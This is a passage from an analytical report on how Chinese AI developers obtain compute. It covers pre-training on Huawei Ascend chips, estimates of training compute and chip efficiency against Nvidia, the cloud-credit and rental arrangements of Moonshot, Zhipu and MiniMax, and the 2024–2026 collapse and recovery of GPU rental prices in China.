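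Nearly a year later, Shen wrote in *Can Chinese silicon replace Nvidia?* (2026) that no top Chinese model was known to have been pre-trained on Chinese chips. That presumably includes Ernie, so as of June 2026 Baidu had apparently not announced a flagship model pre-trained on Kunlun chips alone. Baidu may still use them for smaller models, post-training or inference.

iFlytek had a stronger reason to switch, because the United States put it on the Entity List in 2019. Its Spark 3.5, from January 2024, was reportedly the first large language model trained entirely on Chinese hardware, and a reasoning model, Spark X1, followed a year later. These were exceptions. Epoch AI looked at 130 Chinese language models released between 2017 and 2024 and found that developers had trained more than 90% of them on Western chips.

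### Huawei's Pangu models

In the spring of 2025, Huawei published detailed reports on two large Pangu models that have similar names but are very different.

The first, described in *Pangu Ultra* (2025), is a dense model with 135 billion parameters. Huawei pre-trained it on 13.2 trillion tokens, which by the usual rule of thumb took

6 × (135 × 10^9) × (13.2 × 10^12) ≈ 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP.

That is slightly more compute than DeepSeek used to pre-train V4-Pro a year later. Huawei reports utilisation of more than 50% on 8,192 Ascend chips. If they were 910Bs, each with a theoretical speed of 376 trillion 16-bit operations per second, the run would have taken about 80 days.

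Much of the engineering went into keeping the chips busy. Huawei divided the model's layers among groups of chips, which process each batch of text in turn. The last groups wait for the first batch to reach them, and the first groups run out of work before the others finish. Huawei cut this idle time from 30% to 7% by giving each group several smaller, separate pieces of the model.

The second model, described in *Pangu Ultra MoE* (2025), is a mixture of experts. Huawei simulated about 10,000 designs to find one that suited its chips. It then raised utilisation from 18.9% on about 4,000 chips to 30% on about 6,000, and the larger cluster processed 1.46 million tokens per second.

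Huawei's design is very close to DeepSeek's V3, so the two training runs allow a rare direct comparison of the chips. Both models have 61 layers and 256 experts per layer, eight of which the router picks for each token. Huawei's cluster processed about 240 tokens per second per Ascend. V3's pre-training averaged about 1,540 tokens per second per H800, calculated from DeepSeek's figures, which is more than six times as many. The H800's higher speed in 16-bit arithmetic explains a factor of about 2.6 if the Ascends were 910Bs. The rest probably comes from DeepSeek's use of 8-bit arithmetic, its fuller use of each chip, and differences in how the two companies measured their runs.

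At Huawei's speed, V3's 14.8 trillion tokens would have taken about 117 days. DeepSeek needed 54, with a third as many chips.

Huawei sells the chips, so it had an interest in showing that they can train large models. But it also published the low starting figures and the problems it ran into, which makes its account more believable than a press release.

### LongCat 2.0

Meituan released LongCat 2.0 on June 30, 2026 and said it had trained the model from scratch on 50,000 Chinese chips, according to The Standard's *China's Meituan says new AI model trained on domestic chips*. The company entered AI late, founding its LongCat team in 2023 and launching its first model in 2025.

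The model has 1.6 trillion parameters, of which it uses about 48 billion for a typical token, and Meituan pre-trained it on more than 35 trillion tokens. That gives

6 × (48 × 10^9) × (35 × 10^12) ≈ 1.0 × 10^25 FLOP.

Cunningham estimates that the run took about 33 days. He assumes 50,000 chips similar to Huawei's Ascend 910B, running at the 30% utilisation that Huawei reported for its mixture-of-experts model. Without interruptions, those chips would need just over 20 days. He also assumes that failures, restarts and delays left only 40% to 75% of the time for useful training, which implies a run of 27 to 51 days. His 33-day estimate corresponds to about 62%.

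He may have allowed for too much lost time. The *LongCat-Flash Technical Report* (2025) gives an availability of 98.48% over a 30-day run for Meituan's previous large model. If availability was nearly as high for LongCat 2.0, the run took about three weeks.

Meituan's own figure for the compute used is too vague to settle this. An early version of the model card, *LongCat-2.0*, refers to "millions of accelerator-hours", but *LongCat 2.0* (Nugraha, 2026) quotes the figure as "millions of accelerator-days". Cunningham estimates 1.7 million accelerator-days, or about 40 million accelerator-hours, which is roughly compatible with either phrase.

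Meituan has not named the maker of its training chips, but Huawei is the most likely. TechRadar's *Chinese DoorDash rival smashes open source record with 1.6-trillion-parameter LLM* reports that Meituan used Huawei's software library for communication between chips.

It is harder to tell which Huawei chip Meituan used. Meituan wrote that each of its accelerators had much less memory than an H800, which has 80 gigabytes. Cunningham takes this to rule out the Ascend 910C, which has 128. But a 910C is two pieces of silicon in one package. *SLAI T-Rex*, which reports training on 910Cs, lists 64 gigabytes per device, presumably because the software treats each half as a separate device. Meituan may have counted the same way. *LongCat-Flash-Thinking-2601 Technical Report* (Gui, Li and colleagues, 2026) had already described a Meituan cluster whose accelerators had about 60 gigabytes of usable memory.

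The layout of the cluster also fits the 910C. Meituan connected its machines in groups of up to 48. If each machine held eight chips, a full group would have 384, the same number as Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 system. The 910C therefore seems at least as likely as the 910B. Each half of a 910C is about as fast as a 910B, so Cunningham's estimate would still hold if Meituan counted each half as a chip. If it counted whole 910Cs, the run would have taken about half as long.

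All the direct evidence about the run comes from Meituan. The company described the chips as domestic in its Chinese-language announcement. In its English launch post, it said only that it had used "over 50K AI ASICs" (chips designed for one kind of work) and, according to Nugraha, never mentioned China. Meituan had reasons to address the two audiences differently, since Beijing wants companies to use Chinese chips, while American export rules make it legally risky to use Huawei's anywhere in the world, as Epoch AI points out.

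An earlier paper makes the claim more credible. *DORA* (2026), on Meituan's reinforcement learning system for LongCat, describes tests with a model of about 500 billion parameters on "a production cluster of non-CUDA accelerators". CUDA is Nvidia's software for programming its chips, so Meituan was already using other companies' hardware on a large scale two months before it released LongCat 2.0.

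Meituan probably owns the cluster, because its launch post refers to "our accelerators", though a company with a long lease might write the same.

LongCat 2.0 is a capable model but not a leading one. In Meituan's own comparison, it beat Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro on three programming tests but trailed Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 on those three and on four of the other seven tests. Cunningham cites independent tests that rank it lower, around Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. The chips are probably not the reason. LongCat 2.0 and V4-Pro are almost the same size and used similar amounts of pre-training compute, and slow chips make a training run longer or more expensive but don't necessarily make the model worse. Meituan's data, methods and experience are likelier explanations, although a company with slower chips also has less computing power for the experiments that improve its methods.

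### Post-training and smaller runs

In June 2026 a group in Shenzhen announced that it had post-trained DeepSeek-V4-Pro on at least 1,000 Ascend 910Cs. Feng (2026), in *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China’s AI self-reliance*, names the partners as Huawei, the Shenzhen Loop Area Institute and two other research institutions in the city, but does not identify the cluster's owner. The source was a social media post by the Shenzhen government. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model* objected that the announcement gave no test results, duration or measure of efficiency.

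*SLAI T-Rex* reported test results and a measure of efficiency the following month. The team continued pre-training DeepSeek's finished V4-Pro model on specialist text in operations research, the branch of mathematics that deals with problems such as scheduling and delivery routes, and then tuned it on about 10,000 selected examples. The model's average score on four tests in the subject rose from 70% to 77%.

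The team updated all 1.6 trillion of the model's parameters, which is much harder than the common shortcut of training a small add-on. But this took only a tiny fraction of the computation DeepSeek used for pre-training, and a 1,000-chip cluster avoids most of the problems of a 50,000-chip one. The work is therefore good evidence that Ascend chips can adapt a very large model, but weak evidence that they can pre-train one.

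Chi and Xu (2026) report in *China’s AI shifts to software-hardware synergized iteration* that ByteDance's Seed group has confirmed pre-training its open Seed-OSS models on Chinese chips. Earlier reports had linked ByteDance's Chinese chips mainly with inference. Chi and Xu write for Global Times, a state newspaper that promotes Chinese technology, and they don't give the models' size or the number of chips. They describe the work as experience for later, larger training runs, so ByteDance probably hasn't moved its flagship models to Chinese hardware yet.

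The state-owned operator China Telecom has pre-trained a 285-billion-parameter model on 8,192 Ascend 910Cs, according to *TeleChat to Xing4* (2026). The start-up Zhipu has used Chinese chips to train GLM-Image, an image generator, but this is weak evidence about which chips it used for its large GLM language models, which compete with Qwen and DeepSeek's models.

### Why is training harder than inference?

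Training needs more memory, more communication and more arithmetic than running a finished model.

Chips training a model have to store much more than its parameters. The usual method keeps a precise copy of each parameter and two running averages used to calculate the next adjustment. At four bytes each, these take 12 bytes per parameter, or about 19 terabytes for V4-Pro, which would fill the memory of 300 devices with 64 gigabytes each. For inference, the parameters alone take 1.6 terabytes at one byte each, which would fit on 25 devices. The Shenzhen team had to move some of the data stored for training to the servers' ordinary memory and bring it back in pieces as the chips needed it. At peak, each device still used more than 50 of its 64 gigabytes.

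The more devices share a model, the more they have to communicate. The Shenzhen team found that communication took up 52% of the running time they recorded on the chips. Most of that time went to combining partial results and passing work from one stage of the model to the next. Traffic between experts took up little of it, which the team credited to the fast links inside Huawei's system. Those links still have less than half the capacity of Nvidia's, according to Epoch AI.

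The Ascend 910C also lacks hardware for 8-bit floating-point arithmetic, which the newer 950 series has. DeepSeek has worked around this for inference by converting its models to 8-bit whole numbers. That is much harder in training, because the adjustments to parameters vary too much in size for the range 8-bit whole numbers cover.

Failures also waste more computing time in pre-training, because thousands of chips may have to wait for a repair and then restart from the last saved state. Meituan says it completed LongCat 2.0 without going back to an earlier version of the model. Its precautions included using software to detect random memory errors and arranging calculations to give exactly the same result each time, which makes faults easier to find.

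According to an August 2025 report cited by Tom's Hardware, DeepSeek could not complete a successful training run for its planned R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips, even with Huawei engineers on site, and went back to Nvidia chips.

Huawei's software may be the problem that developers can do most about. Its programming platform, CANN, dates from 2019, 12 years after CUDA. The Shenzhen team's work shows how much immature software can slow training. The team started from an open-source training recipe, with which V4-Pro's utilisation was 11.7%. One of the slowest programs, which calculates adjustments to the model's attention mechanism, took up 17% of the computing time, but the arithmetic units it relied on were busy for less than a tenth of that time because the chips were mostly moving data. The team rewrote such programs, partly with an AI agent built for the purpose, and divided the work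 differently. This raised utilisation to 34.2%, so the same chips did nearly three times as much training.

That utilisation is close to what DeepSeek got from its H800s, measured against their 16-bit speed. Ascend chips can be kept as busy as Nvidia's once engineers have tuned the software for a particular model. But each Ascend chip has a lower peak speed, and utilisation figures normally leave out the time a cluster loses to failures.

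### How Huawei's chips compare with Nvidia's

Cunningham compared the Ascend 950DT, the chip that DeepSeek plans to install at Ulanqab, with Nvidia's GB300.

| Measure | Ascend 950DTs needed to match one GB300 |
|---|---|
| Memory capacity and speed | About 2 |
| Inference throughput | About 3 |
| Arithmetic in comparable number formats | About 5 |
| Training throughput | 8 to 10 |

Huawei does best in inference, which depends heavily on memory speed, because the two chips are closest in memory. Training depends on arithmetic speed, where the gap is about five to one, and slower communication and more lost time widen it to eight or ten to one.

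Cunningham estimated the training ratio with a model he built. He couldn't check it against large training runs on the 950DT, because Huawei wasn't due to launch the chip until late 2026. Comparing V3 with Huawei's similar Pangu model gives the estimate some support, since it shows a gap of about six to one between an H800 and an older Ascend. But software can change such ratios quickly, as the Shenzhen team's threefold improvement shows.

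Liang Wenfeng reportedly said that 200,000 Huawei 950s could do the work of 50,000 GB300s in training a model as large as the world's biggest. On Cunningham's estimate, DeepSeek would need 400,000 to 500,000 of the Huawei chips for the same work.

### Independence at a cost, or continued reliance on Nvidia?

Cunningham concludes that China is approaching practical self-sufficiency in AI hardware, though with a large loss of efficiency. He considers a training run of 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP, about the size he estimates for Moonshot's Kimi K3. He calculates that 50,000 Ascend 950DTs could finish it in about 49 days, though heavy losses to failures could extend that to 146. The same number of GB300s would in theory need about five days. About 27,000 Ascends could finish the run in 90 days.

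On this view, export controls make Chinese models slower and more expensive to train but can't prevent their development. LongCat 2.0 is the best evidence for this view. Its 50,000 chips were a small fraction of those Chinese companies have made, so other large companies could presumably assemble a similar cluster.

The Chinese companies with the best models have mostly not chosen to train them on Chinese chips. Cunningham thinks that DeepSeek and Moonshot still reserve Nvidia chips for their most important runs. Epoch AI reported in 2025 that ByteDance and Tencent planned to use Huawei's chips for inference and Nvidia's for training. Alibaba's use of T-Head chips for its next Qwen model could become an important exception, but the company hasn't disclosed how much of the training runs on them.

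These companies' choices show what they prefer while they still have Nvidia chips, and don't prove that they couldn't manage without them. Huawei and Meituan have provided strong evidence that models can be pre-trained on Chinese hardware at around 10^25 FLOP. The work before the final run is probably harder to do on Chinese chips. Cunningham estimates that the final run may use a fifth or less of the computing power needed to develop a model. If so, a developer needs a large cluster for most of a year to test designs and data, and chips that train at an eighth of the speed allow far fewer experiments in that time. For a company trying to catch up with the frontier, that would be a bigger setback than a few extra weeks of pre-training.

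Training on Chinese chips doesn't remove every foreign dependence either. Epoch AI cites an estimate that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC made more than 2 million of the main silicon dies for Huawei's Ascend 910B and shipped them to shell companies linked to Huawei, despite American controls. TSMC says it complied with all the rules. The 910C uses two of the same dies, so some of the chips used to train these models may well contain silicon made in Taiwan. American officials could restrict the supply of such dies, but they would have no cloud accounts to check, because Huawei and apparently Meituan trained on their own clusters.

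## How do Moonshot, Zhipu and MiniMax get compute?

The start-ups Moonshot, Zhipu and MiniMax seem to rent most of the chips they train on, so they fit the premise that frontier training depends on rented capacity better than other Chinese developers do. But the supplier that appears most often in the evidence is Alibaba Cloud, a Chinese company whose parent has invested in all three.

Moonshot develops the Kimi models, Zhipu the GLM series and MiniMax a series that reached M4 in December 2026. None of them has a shopping or advertising business to pay for data centres. Zhipu and MiniMax are listed in Hong Kong and publish accounts. Moonshot, whose models are the strongest of the three, does not publish accounts, so much of the evidence about its compute comes from Alibaba and the press.

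### Shares in exchange for computing

Cloud credits entitle the holder to a set value of a provider's services. A provider that invests through credits buys shares in a start-up and pays part of the price in computing instead of money.

Alibaba's investment in Moonshot is the best-documented Chinese case of funding reportedly provided partly as cloud credits. Alibaba's *Fiscal Year 2024 Annual Report* records an investment of about $0.8 billion in the year to March 2024, for preferred shares equal to about 36% of Moonshot. The entry doesn't mention credits. A Financial Times article, republished by Futu as *Alibaba leverages cloud business to become a leading AI investor in China*, cites two unnamed people familiar with the deal who said credits made up just under half of the $800 million. Alibaba declined to comment.

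On that account, the deal worked like this:

1. Alibaba agreed to buy shares for about $800 million.
2. It paid a little over half in cash, which Moonshot could spend as it liked.
3. It put the rest, just under $400 million, into an escrow account set aside for Moonshot's cloud bills. Moonshot never received this money.
4. Moonshot used Alibaba Cloud's computers to train and run its models, and the account covered the fees.
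5. The fees returned to Alibaba as cloud revenue.

The article says Alibaba could count the escrowed money as revenue, but doesn't say when. Under ordinary accounting rules, Alibaba would have to wait until Moonshot used the services.

Alibaba got all of the shares for much less than $800 million in cash. At the 20% profit margin it now wants from its cloud business, services priced at $400 million would cost about $320 million to provide, and much of that would be the cost of chips it already had. Alibaba had placed large orders for Nvidia's A800 and H800 before the export controls tightened, and wanted to earn money from the chips before newer ones reduced their value.

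Microsoft and Amazon made similar investments in American AI companies, but they gave cash on the understanding that the start-ups would spend it on their clouds. In both cases, some of the provider's cloud revenue comes from its own money, so growth in that revenue is weaker evidence of demand than it looks.

A Chinese AI scientist told the Financial Times that computing was worth more than cash because few companies, Alibaba among them, could offer a cluster of 10,000 GPUs. Moonshot's $400 million in credits would have rented 10,000 chips for more than two years at the $2 per chip-hour that DeepSeek used to calculate its notional costs. Rents in early 2024 were probably higher, but even at twice that price the credits would have lasted over a year.

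### How free is Moonshot to go elsewhere?

Cloud credits can be spent only with the provider that issued them. If a rival cloud had offered Moonshot the same chips for 20% less, Moonshot would have had to pay in cash while its Alibaba credits sat unused. Alibaba could therefore charge more than the market price without losing the business, at least until the credits ran out. A high price also makes the credits worth less, because $400 million buys half as many hours at $4 as at $2. What Alibaba really paid for its Moonshot shares therefore depended partly on its own cloud prices. One person with knowledge of such deals told the Financial Times that start-ups had less power to negotiate cloud prices because they relied on the big internet companies for funding.

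The credits tied Moonshot to Alibaba only partly, because more than half of the investment was cash and Moonshot has since raised far more from others. Sina's *据报月之暗面与阿里达成2万张英伟达芯片协议 阿里巴巴-W早盘涨超7%* (2026) reports a funding round of more than $3.5 billion. It values Alibaba's stake at about $5 billion of a $33 billion company, or roughly 15%, which is less than half of Alibaba's share in 2024. The article also says that Alibaba joined every round after its first and invested $800 million in all. Alibaba reported investing about that much in a single year, so either its later contributions were small or the total is too low.

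Moonshot still relies on Alibaba for chips. Sina cites an August 2026 Bloomberg report that the two companies had agreed on the use of a cluster of about 20,000 Nvidia chips, which provided a considerable part of the computing power behind Kimi. It is unclear whether Moonshot pays for any of it with credits. Moonshot probably stays with Alibaba more because such clusters are scarce than because of the old credits, since by then it had billions of dollars to spend and could have gone to another supplier if one had a similar cluster available.

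Moonshot has looked for other suppliers. It can get Blackwell chips through Southeast Asia, according to a report cited by AI钦天监, and is reportedly seeking remote access to chips in Europe (Hess, 2026, *Moonshot AI reportedly seeking access to Nvidia GPUs through European neoclouds*).

### What trained Kimi K2 and K3?

Moonshot trained Kimi K2 on Nvidia H800s, eight to a server, according to its July 2025 technical report, which doesn't identify the cluster's owner. Alibaba had bought many H800s, so Moonshot could well have trained K2 on Alibaba Cloud, but other Chinese companies had bought them too.

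K2 uses 32 billion parameters for each token, and Moonshot pre-trained it on 15.5 trillion tokens. The rule of thumb gives about 3.0 × 10^24 FLOP, slightly less than DeepSeek used for V3. 5,000 H800s running at the speed DeepSeek got from its own would have needed about 20 days for the pre-training.

Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July 2026, is a much larger model with 104 billion active parameters. Its pre-training compute also depends on the number of training tokens, for which 35 trillion is an assumption and not a figure from Moonshot. It is a reasonable one because DeepSeek used 33 trillion for V4-Pro and Meituan more than 35 trillion for LongCat 2.0. On that assumption, the calculation is

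6 × (104 × 10^9) × (35 × 10^12) ≈ 2.2 × 10^25 FLOP.

That is about seven times as much compute as K2 and more than twice as much as V4-Pro. The total would be 1.2 × 10^25 if Moonshot used only 20 trillion tokens, and 3.1 × 10^25 if it used 50 trillion. Cunningham's estimate of 2.4 × 10^25 would correspond to about 38 trillion tokens.

A cluster like the one at Alibaba could handle a run of this size. If its 20,000 chips were H800s working as fast as DeepSeek's, they would finish in about 37 days. If they were H20s, which do about 0.15 times as much arithmetic, they would need around eight months. Capacity rented from Alibaba could therefore have trained K3, but there is no confirmation that it did, since Sina doesn't give the type of chip and Bloomberg reported the deal only after K3 had come out. The American government says instead that Moonshot bought Blackwell systems and also rented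 time on foreign clouds, according to *China's Moonshot AI reportedly used Nvidia Blackwell chips for training Kimi K3* (Ferreira, 2026). If so, Moonshot owns some of its hardware rather than renting all of it.

### The servers in Qingyang

*Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China* (Stan, 2026) describes a much smaller deal. According to financing documents that Bloomberg found, Moonshot agreed in August 2026 to rent 32 servers with Nvidia B300 chips in Qingyang, a city in western China. Nvidia needs an American licence to sell the B300 to China, and Bloomberg couldn't confirm whether anyone had obtained one.

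The servers belonged to Lingmeixin, a Beijing company that describes itself on its website as a distributor of DJI drones. It had bought them from a company that mainly sells alcoholic drinks. To pay for them, Lingmeixin borrowed 200 million yuan ($30 million) from a Beijing bank and pledged the servers and its contract with Moonshot as security. The contract was worth 432 million yuan, or about $2 million per server. Bloomberg estimated that this was roughly 350% above the going rate in the United States.

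Moonshot disputes the documents, saying it had no business relationship with the owner of the servers and neither took part in the financing nor approved it. After Bloomberg asked for comment, Moonshot's name no longer appeared in the records.

A bank that lends against a contract has good reason to check that the contract is real, which makes the documents more credible. But a small company that wanted a loan also had a reason to invent a famous customer. The change to the records doesn't settle the question, because someone could have made it to hide a real deal or to correct a false claim.

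Even if the deal was real, it can't explain how Moonshot trained K3, which was already out by August. The deal was also too small. Servers of this type normally hold eight chips, which would make 256 chips in total, equivalent to about 640 H100s. At 40% utilisation, they would take 2.7 years to complete K3's estimated pre-training. Moonshot could still use them for experiments, post-training or serving users.

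The deal matters more as an example of who can provide compute. American rules for cloud companies would not cover a drone distributor in Beijing, and a regulator would be unlikely to think of looking for one. If Moonshot did agree to pay several times the American price, it must also have found it very hard to rent good chips in the usual way.

### Zhipu's accounts

TechNode cites a report that Moonshot has filed confidentially for a Hong Kong listing, so it may soon have to publish its own figures. Moonshot would not comment. Zhipu listed in Hong Kong in January 2026 under its formal name, Knowledge Atlas Technology, and its *Annual Results Announcement for the Year Ended 31 December 2025* contains audited figures.

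| Million yuan | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 312 | 724 |
| Research and development | 2,195 | 3,180 |
| Capital spending | 462 | 75 |
| Property and equipment at year end | 866 | 656 |
| Lease liabilities at year end | 671 | 545 |

Zhipu's capital spending fell by 84% in 2025, although it needed far more computing power that year. In 2024 it had mainly leased computing equipment, which it counted as capital spending. In 2025 it leased some equipment but mainly bought computing services, which count as running costs. Its capital spending is therefore a misleading measure of its computing power. The switch also moved Zhipu closer to the kind of renting that Egan and Heim had in mind, in which the provider runs the machines and can measure their use.

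Computing probably accounts for more than half of Zhipu's research costs. The company's whole payroll, including share awards, came to 1,363 million yuan in 2025. Even if every employee had worked in research, that would leave 1,817 million yuan, or 57% of research spending, for other costs. Some of this went on data and depreciation, but Zhipu names staff and fees to outside computing suppliers as the two main reasons its research costs rose. If the whole 1,817 million yuan (about $250 million) had gone on renting Hopper chips at $2 an hour, it would have paid for roughly 14,000 of them all year.

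Zhipu owns little in comparison. Its balance sheet lists 656 million yuan of property and equipment, which presumably includes leased servers and offices, since leased assets have no separate line. Even the full amount would buy fewer than 5,000 H200s at $20,000 each, the price ByteDance hoped to pay.

Zhipu spreads its purchases across several suppliers. The largest accounted for 33.1% of purchases in 2022 and 13.4% in the first half of 2025, when the five largest together accounted for about half. These figures include hardware and data as well as computing services, so Zhipu may depend more heavily on a few suppliers for computing alone. It lists its reliance on outside computing suppliers among its main risks, because an interruption or a price rise would hurt its business.

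Zhipu's users pay for very little of its training. Its gross profit, the revenue left after the direct costs of serving customers, was 297 million yuan in 2025, enough to cover about 9% of its research spending. Investors and banks have to supply the rest.

Zhipu spent nearly all the money from its stock market listing in under six months. Jiemian's *China's Zhipu AI debuts in Hong Kong* puts the net proceeds at HK$4.17 billion, 70% of which Zhipu planned to spend on developing models. KrASIA's *Moonshot AI’s IPO needs a new story after Kimi K3* reports that Zhipu had used more than 93% of the proceeds by the end of June. That is at least HK$3.9 billion, or about 3.5 billion yuan, which is more than it spent on research in all of 2025.

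KrASIA links this period to higher capital spending on computing, and Zhipu's balance sheet on etnet shows that property and equipment grew by about 200 million yuan, to 855 million, by June. Even allowing for depreciation, that increase is small compared with 3.5 billion yuan. Zhipu seems to be buying or leasing a little more equipment while still spending most of its money on services and staff.

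### MiniMax and Alibaba Cloud

MiniMax's dependence on Alibaba, a shareholder, is easier to measure because MiniMax's prospectus disclosed its purchases from Alibaba. According to Tiger Brokers' *Another AI Unicorn Rushes for Hong Kong IPO*, MiniMax bought $40,000 of cloud services from Alibaba in 2022 and $58.4 million in the first nine months of 2025. At $2 an hour per chip, $58.4 million would pay for about 4,500 Hopper chips around the clock for those nine months.

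At the same rate, MiniMax would have paid Alibaba Cloud about $78 million over the full year. Taibo gives its research and development spending for 2025 as $253 million, so the payments would equal about 31% of that. Computing's actual share of research costs could be lower, because some of the cloud services ran finished models for users, or higher, because this figure leaves out any purchases from other providers. MiniMax attributed the 34% rise in its research spending partly to the cloud costs of training. Like Zhipu, it depends on investors to pay those costs, since its gross profit was only $20 million.

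Alibaba holds 13.66% of MiniMax's shares but only 3.64% of the votes, and an Alibaba investment executive sits on MiniMax's board. With so few votes, Alibaba could hardly dictate where MiniMax rents its chips, although Yicai Global's *China's MiniMax to Become Fastest AI Firm to Go Public* lists it among the controlling shareholders. Tencent, which also has a cloud business, owns another 2.6% of the shares. It isn't clear whether MiniMax paid Alibaba with credits or cash. MiniMax had almost $1.1 billion in reserve in September 2025, so by then it could afford to pay cash.

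### The shortages of 2026

All three companies ran short of computing power during 2026, starting with Zhipu. When it released GLM-5 in February, demand used up nearly all of its reserve within the week, AI钦天监 reports, and Zhipu stopped selling its Coding Plan, a subscription for programmers and one of its main products. It reopened sales as it obtained more capacity. Zhipu also raised the price of the Coding Plan by 30%. Between the end of 2025 and its annual results, it raised the price of direct access to its models by 83%, but customers still wanted more than it could supply.

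Moonshot also ran short of compute in July. In the two days after K3's release, requests brought its clusters close to their limits, according to KrASIA, and it temporarily stopped accepting new subscribers so that it could serve existing ones. Moonshot was raising billions of dollars around then, so a lack of money was probably not the main cause.

These were shortages of inference capacity, but they can affect training too, because a developer that rents a fixed number of chips has to choose between serving customers and training its next model when the same chips can do both. Unlike Alibaba, which can hold back capacity from its cloud customers, Moonshot and Zhipu have to find a provider willing to rent them more chips.

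Moonshot and Zhipu have since found foreign companies to take over some of their inference. In September, Moonshot confirmed that Amazon's cloud would offer K3 through its Bedrock service in return for a share of the revenue, and Zhipu announced similar agreements with several large foreign cloud providers. The cloud company finds the customers and supplies the chips, which leaves more of the developer's rented chips free for training. The Amazon deal makes Moonshot depend on a Western cloud only for sales and inference. A customer check on Bedrock would show which businesses use K3, but not where Moonshot trained it.

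MiniMax's shortage affected the development of the model itself. Chi and Xu report that on December 6, 2026, its founder, Yan Junjie, gave the newly released M4 a score of 50 out of 100 and said that limited computing power had been the biggest constraint in building it. His explanation is plausible because founders rarely criticize their own product at its launch, and it fits what happened at Zhipu and Moonshot. However, scarcity is also a convenient excuse for a disappointing model, and Yan promised a stronger version soon.

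MiniMax responded by redesigning the model and the system that runs it. A standard model compares each new token with all the earlier ones, which takes a lot of computation in long texts. M4 uses sparse attention, which selects only about 0.2% of the earlier data for the calculation. In a text of a million tokens, that would be about 2,000. MiniMax also used solid-state drives directly in the computation, presumably to save the scarcer memory on the accelerators. Yan said these changes had made M4 55 times as efficient as it was two months earlier. He didn't specify the task, and the gain is probably largest with very long texts. Sparse attention saves far less in pre-training, where most texts are much shorter, so MiniMax would still need to rent a large cluster for its next model.

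## Why did Chinese GPU rental prices collapse, and what followed?

Renting a server with eight Nvidia H100s in China cost 120,000 to 180,000 yuan a month in early 2024. By the end of that year, the price had fallen to about 75,000 yuan because companies and local governments had bought more chips than developers wanted to rent. Rents fell further in 2025 but had recovered to about 96,000 yuan by November 2026. Little of China's large rental market was suitable for frontier training, even when most of the chips were idle.

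### Who rents out chips?

The Chinese term for this business is 算力租赁, or "computing power rental". Shanghai Metals Market, which reports metal prices and now chip rents, uses it for any paid, temporary access to chips, whatever the length of the contract (SMM, 2026).

The biggest investors are technology companies. ChinaTalk's *China's weird chip surplus explained* cites estimates from the business magazine Caijing that Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu would together spend more than 130 billion yuan on capital investment in 2024. Two state-owned telecom companies, China Mobile and China Telecom, planned to spend 84.5 billion yuan on computing power. Local governments and other state-owned companies invited bids for at least 30 AI computing centres, worth at least 27.5 billion yuan, between January and mid-October. These figures don't measure how much capacity was for rent, since the technology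 companies use many of their chips themselves.

There are also brokers who buy Nvidia servers to rent out, such as the drone distributor that reportedly supplied Moonshot in Qingyang. Some companies now rent out chips without buying them. SMM's *NVIDIA GPU 부족으로 전대 물결 촉발, 분산 자원 통합이 주류로 부상* (2026) describes platforms that take over scattered chips from small data centres and sublet them. Subletting needs less money up front, but it makes a reliable service harder to offer, and the owner of a chip may not know who is using it.

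Nobody seems to have a good figure for the size of the rental market. 中财网's *AI算力持续短缺 算力租赁行业量价齐升* (2026) puts it at 260 billion yuan ($38 billion) this year. At November's rents, that would pay for about 1.8 million H100s all year, nearly as many H100-equivalents as all Chinese companies owned at the end of 2025. But Xie Rendong, a manager at Tencent's cloud business for financial companies, implied that rentals make up only 5% of China's computing supply, according to Yicai Global's *China's Computing Power Sector Faces Resource Mismatch, Experts Say* (2026). Both estimates can't be right if they refer to the same thing, and the larger one probably includes other cloud services.

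### How far did rents fall?

The table shows rents for a server with eight H100s. The dollar figures are approximate and assume 720 hours in a month.

| Date | Yuan per server per month | Dollars per chip per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2024 | 120,000–180,000 | 2.90–4.30 |
| Late 2024 | 75,000 | 1.80 |
| March 2025 | 75,000 | 1.80 |
| Around October 2025 | 50,000–60,000 | 1.20–1.50 |
| April 2026 | 80,000–90,000 | 2.00–2.30 |
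| July 2026 | 75,000–80,000 | 1.90–2.05 |
| November 2026 | 96,000 | 2.45 |

The 2024 prices come from the Chinese technology site 36Kr, via KrASIA's *Nvidia GPU rentals drop sharply, but experts say no cause for panic* (2024). KrASIA lists them per card, but that must be a mistake, because 75,000 yuan a month for a single H100 would be more than $14 an hour.

MIT Technology Review made the fall widely known outside China with a March 2025 report on idle data centres. TechSpot's summary of the report gives a drop from around 180,000 yuan to 75,000. These figures match the top of 36Kr's range for early 2024 and its price for later that year, so the report may have relied on 36Kr and isn't clearly independent confirmation. The fall was 58% from the top of 36Kr's range and 38% from the bottom.

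Other chips became cheaper too, including the A100, which Nvidia could no longer sell to China without a US licence. In September 2024, small Chinese providers were charging about $6 an hour for a server with eight A100s, compared with about $10 in the United States, according to a Financial Times report cited in Wccftech's *NVIDIA’s AI Chip Renting Services In China Are Much Cheaper*.

### Why did so many chips have no users?

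The surplus grew out of a shortage in 2023, when many Chinese companies were developing language models in what the press called the "battle of the hundred models". Buyers also expected tighter export controls. A planner at one large technology company told Caijing that the company had paid 1.5 to 2 times Nvidia's official prices that year, and had even bought small stocks from minor distributors.

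Many buyers had no experience of running AI clusters and assumed that chips would make money because they were scarce. EMARKETER reports that local officials wanted to build prestigious projects that would help their careers while the property market was weak. It also cites MIT Technology Review's finding that some operators never meant to use their centres for AI and were after subsidised electricity or state-backed loans. Low rents would not have deterred those operators.

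Demand for training then dropped. By October 2024 the government had approved 188 models for public release, but only about 10% of their developers were still training models, according to the technology news site TMTPost. Nearly half had switched to building applications. ChinaTalk warns that TMTPost gave no source for these numbers, but Caijing also described a fall in training demand before demand for inference had grown enough to replace it.

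Rents had already fallen to 75,000 yuan by the time DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025. R1, often given as a cause of the collapse, may have contributed to the further fall that year. According to TechSpot's summary, reasoning models moved demand towards inference, which needs quick responses, and remote centres built for training were poorly suited to it.

But distance is only a small part of that problem. A reasoning model can take many seconds to answer, and even a site ten times as far from Beijing as Ulanqab would add only a small fraction of a second. Bad networks inside the centres, unsuitable chips and inexperienced operators better explain why customers stayed away.

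### How much of the capacity was idle?

TMTPost estimated that China's AI computing centres made 1.7 billion card-hours available in the first half of 2024 and that customers used 560 million, about a third. That is equivalent to having about 390,000 cards available around the clock, with about 260,000 idle on average.

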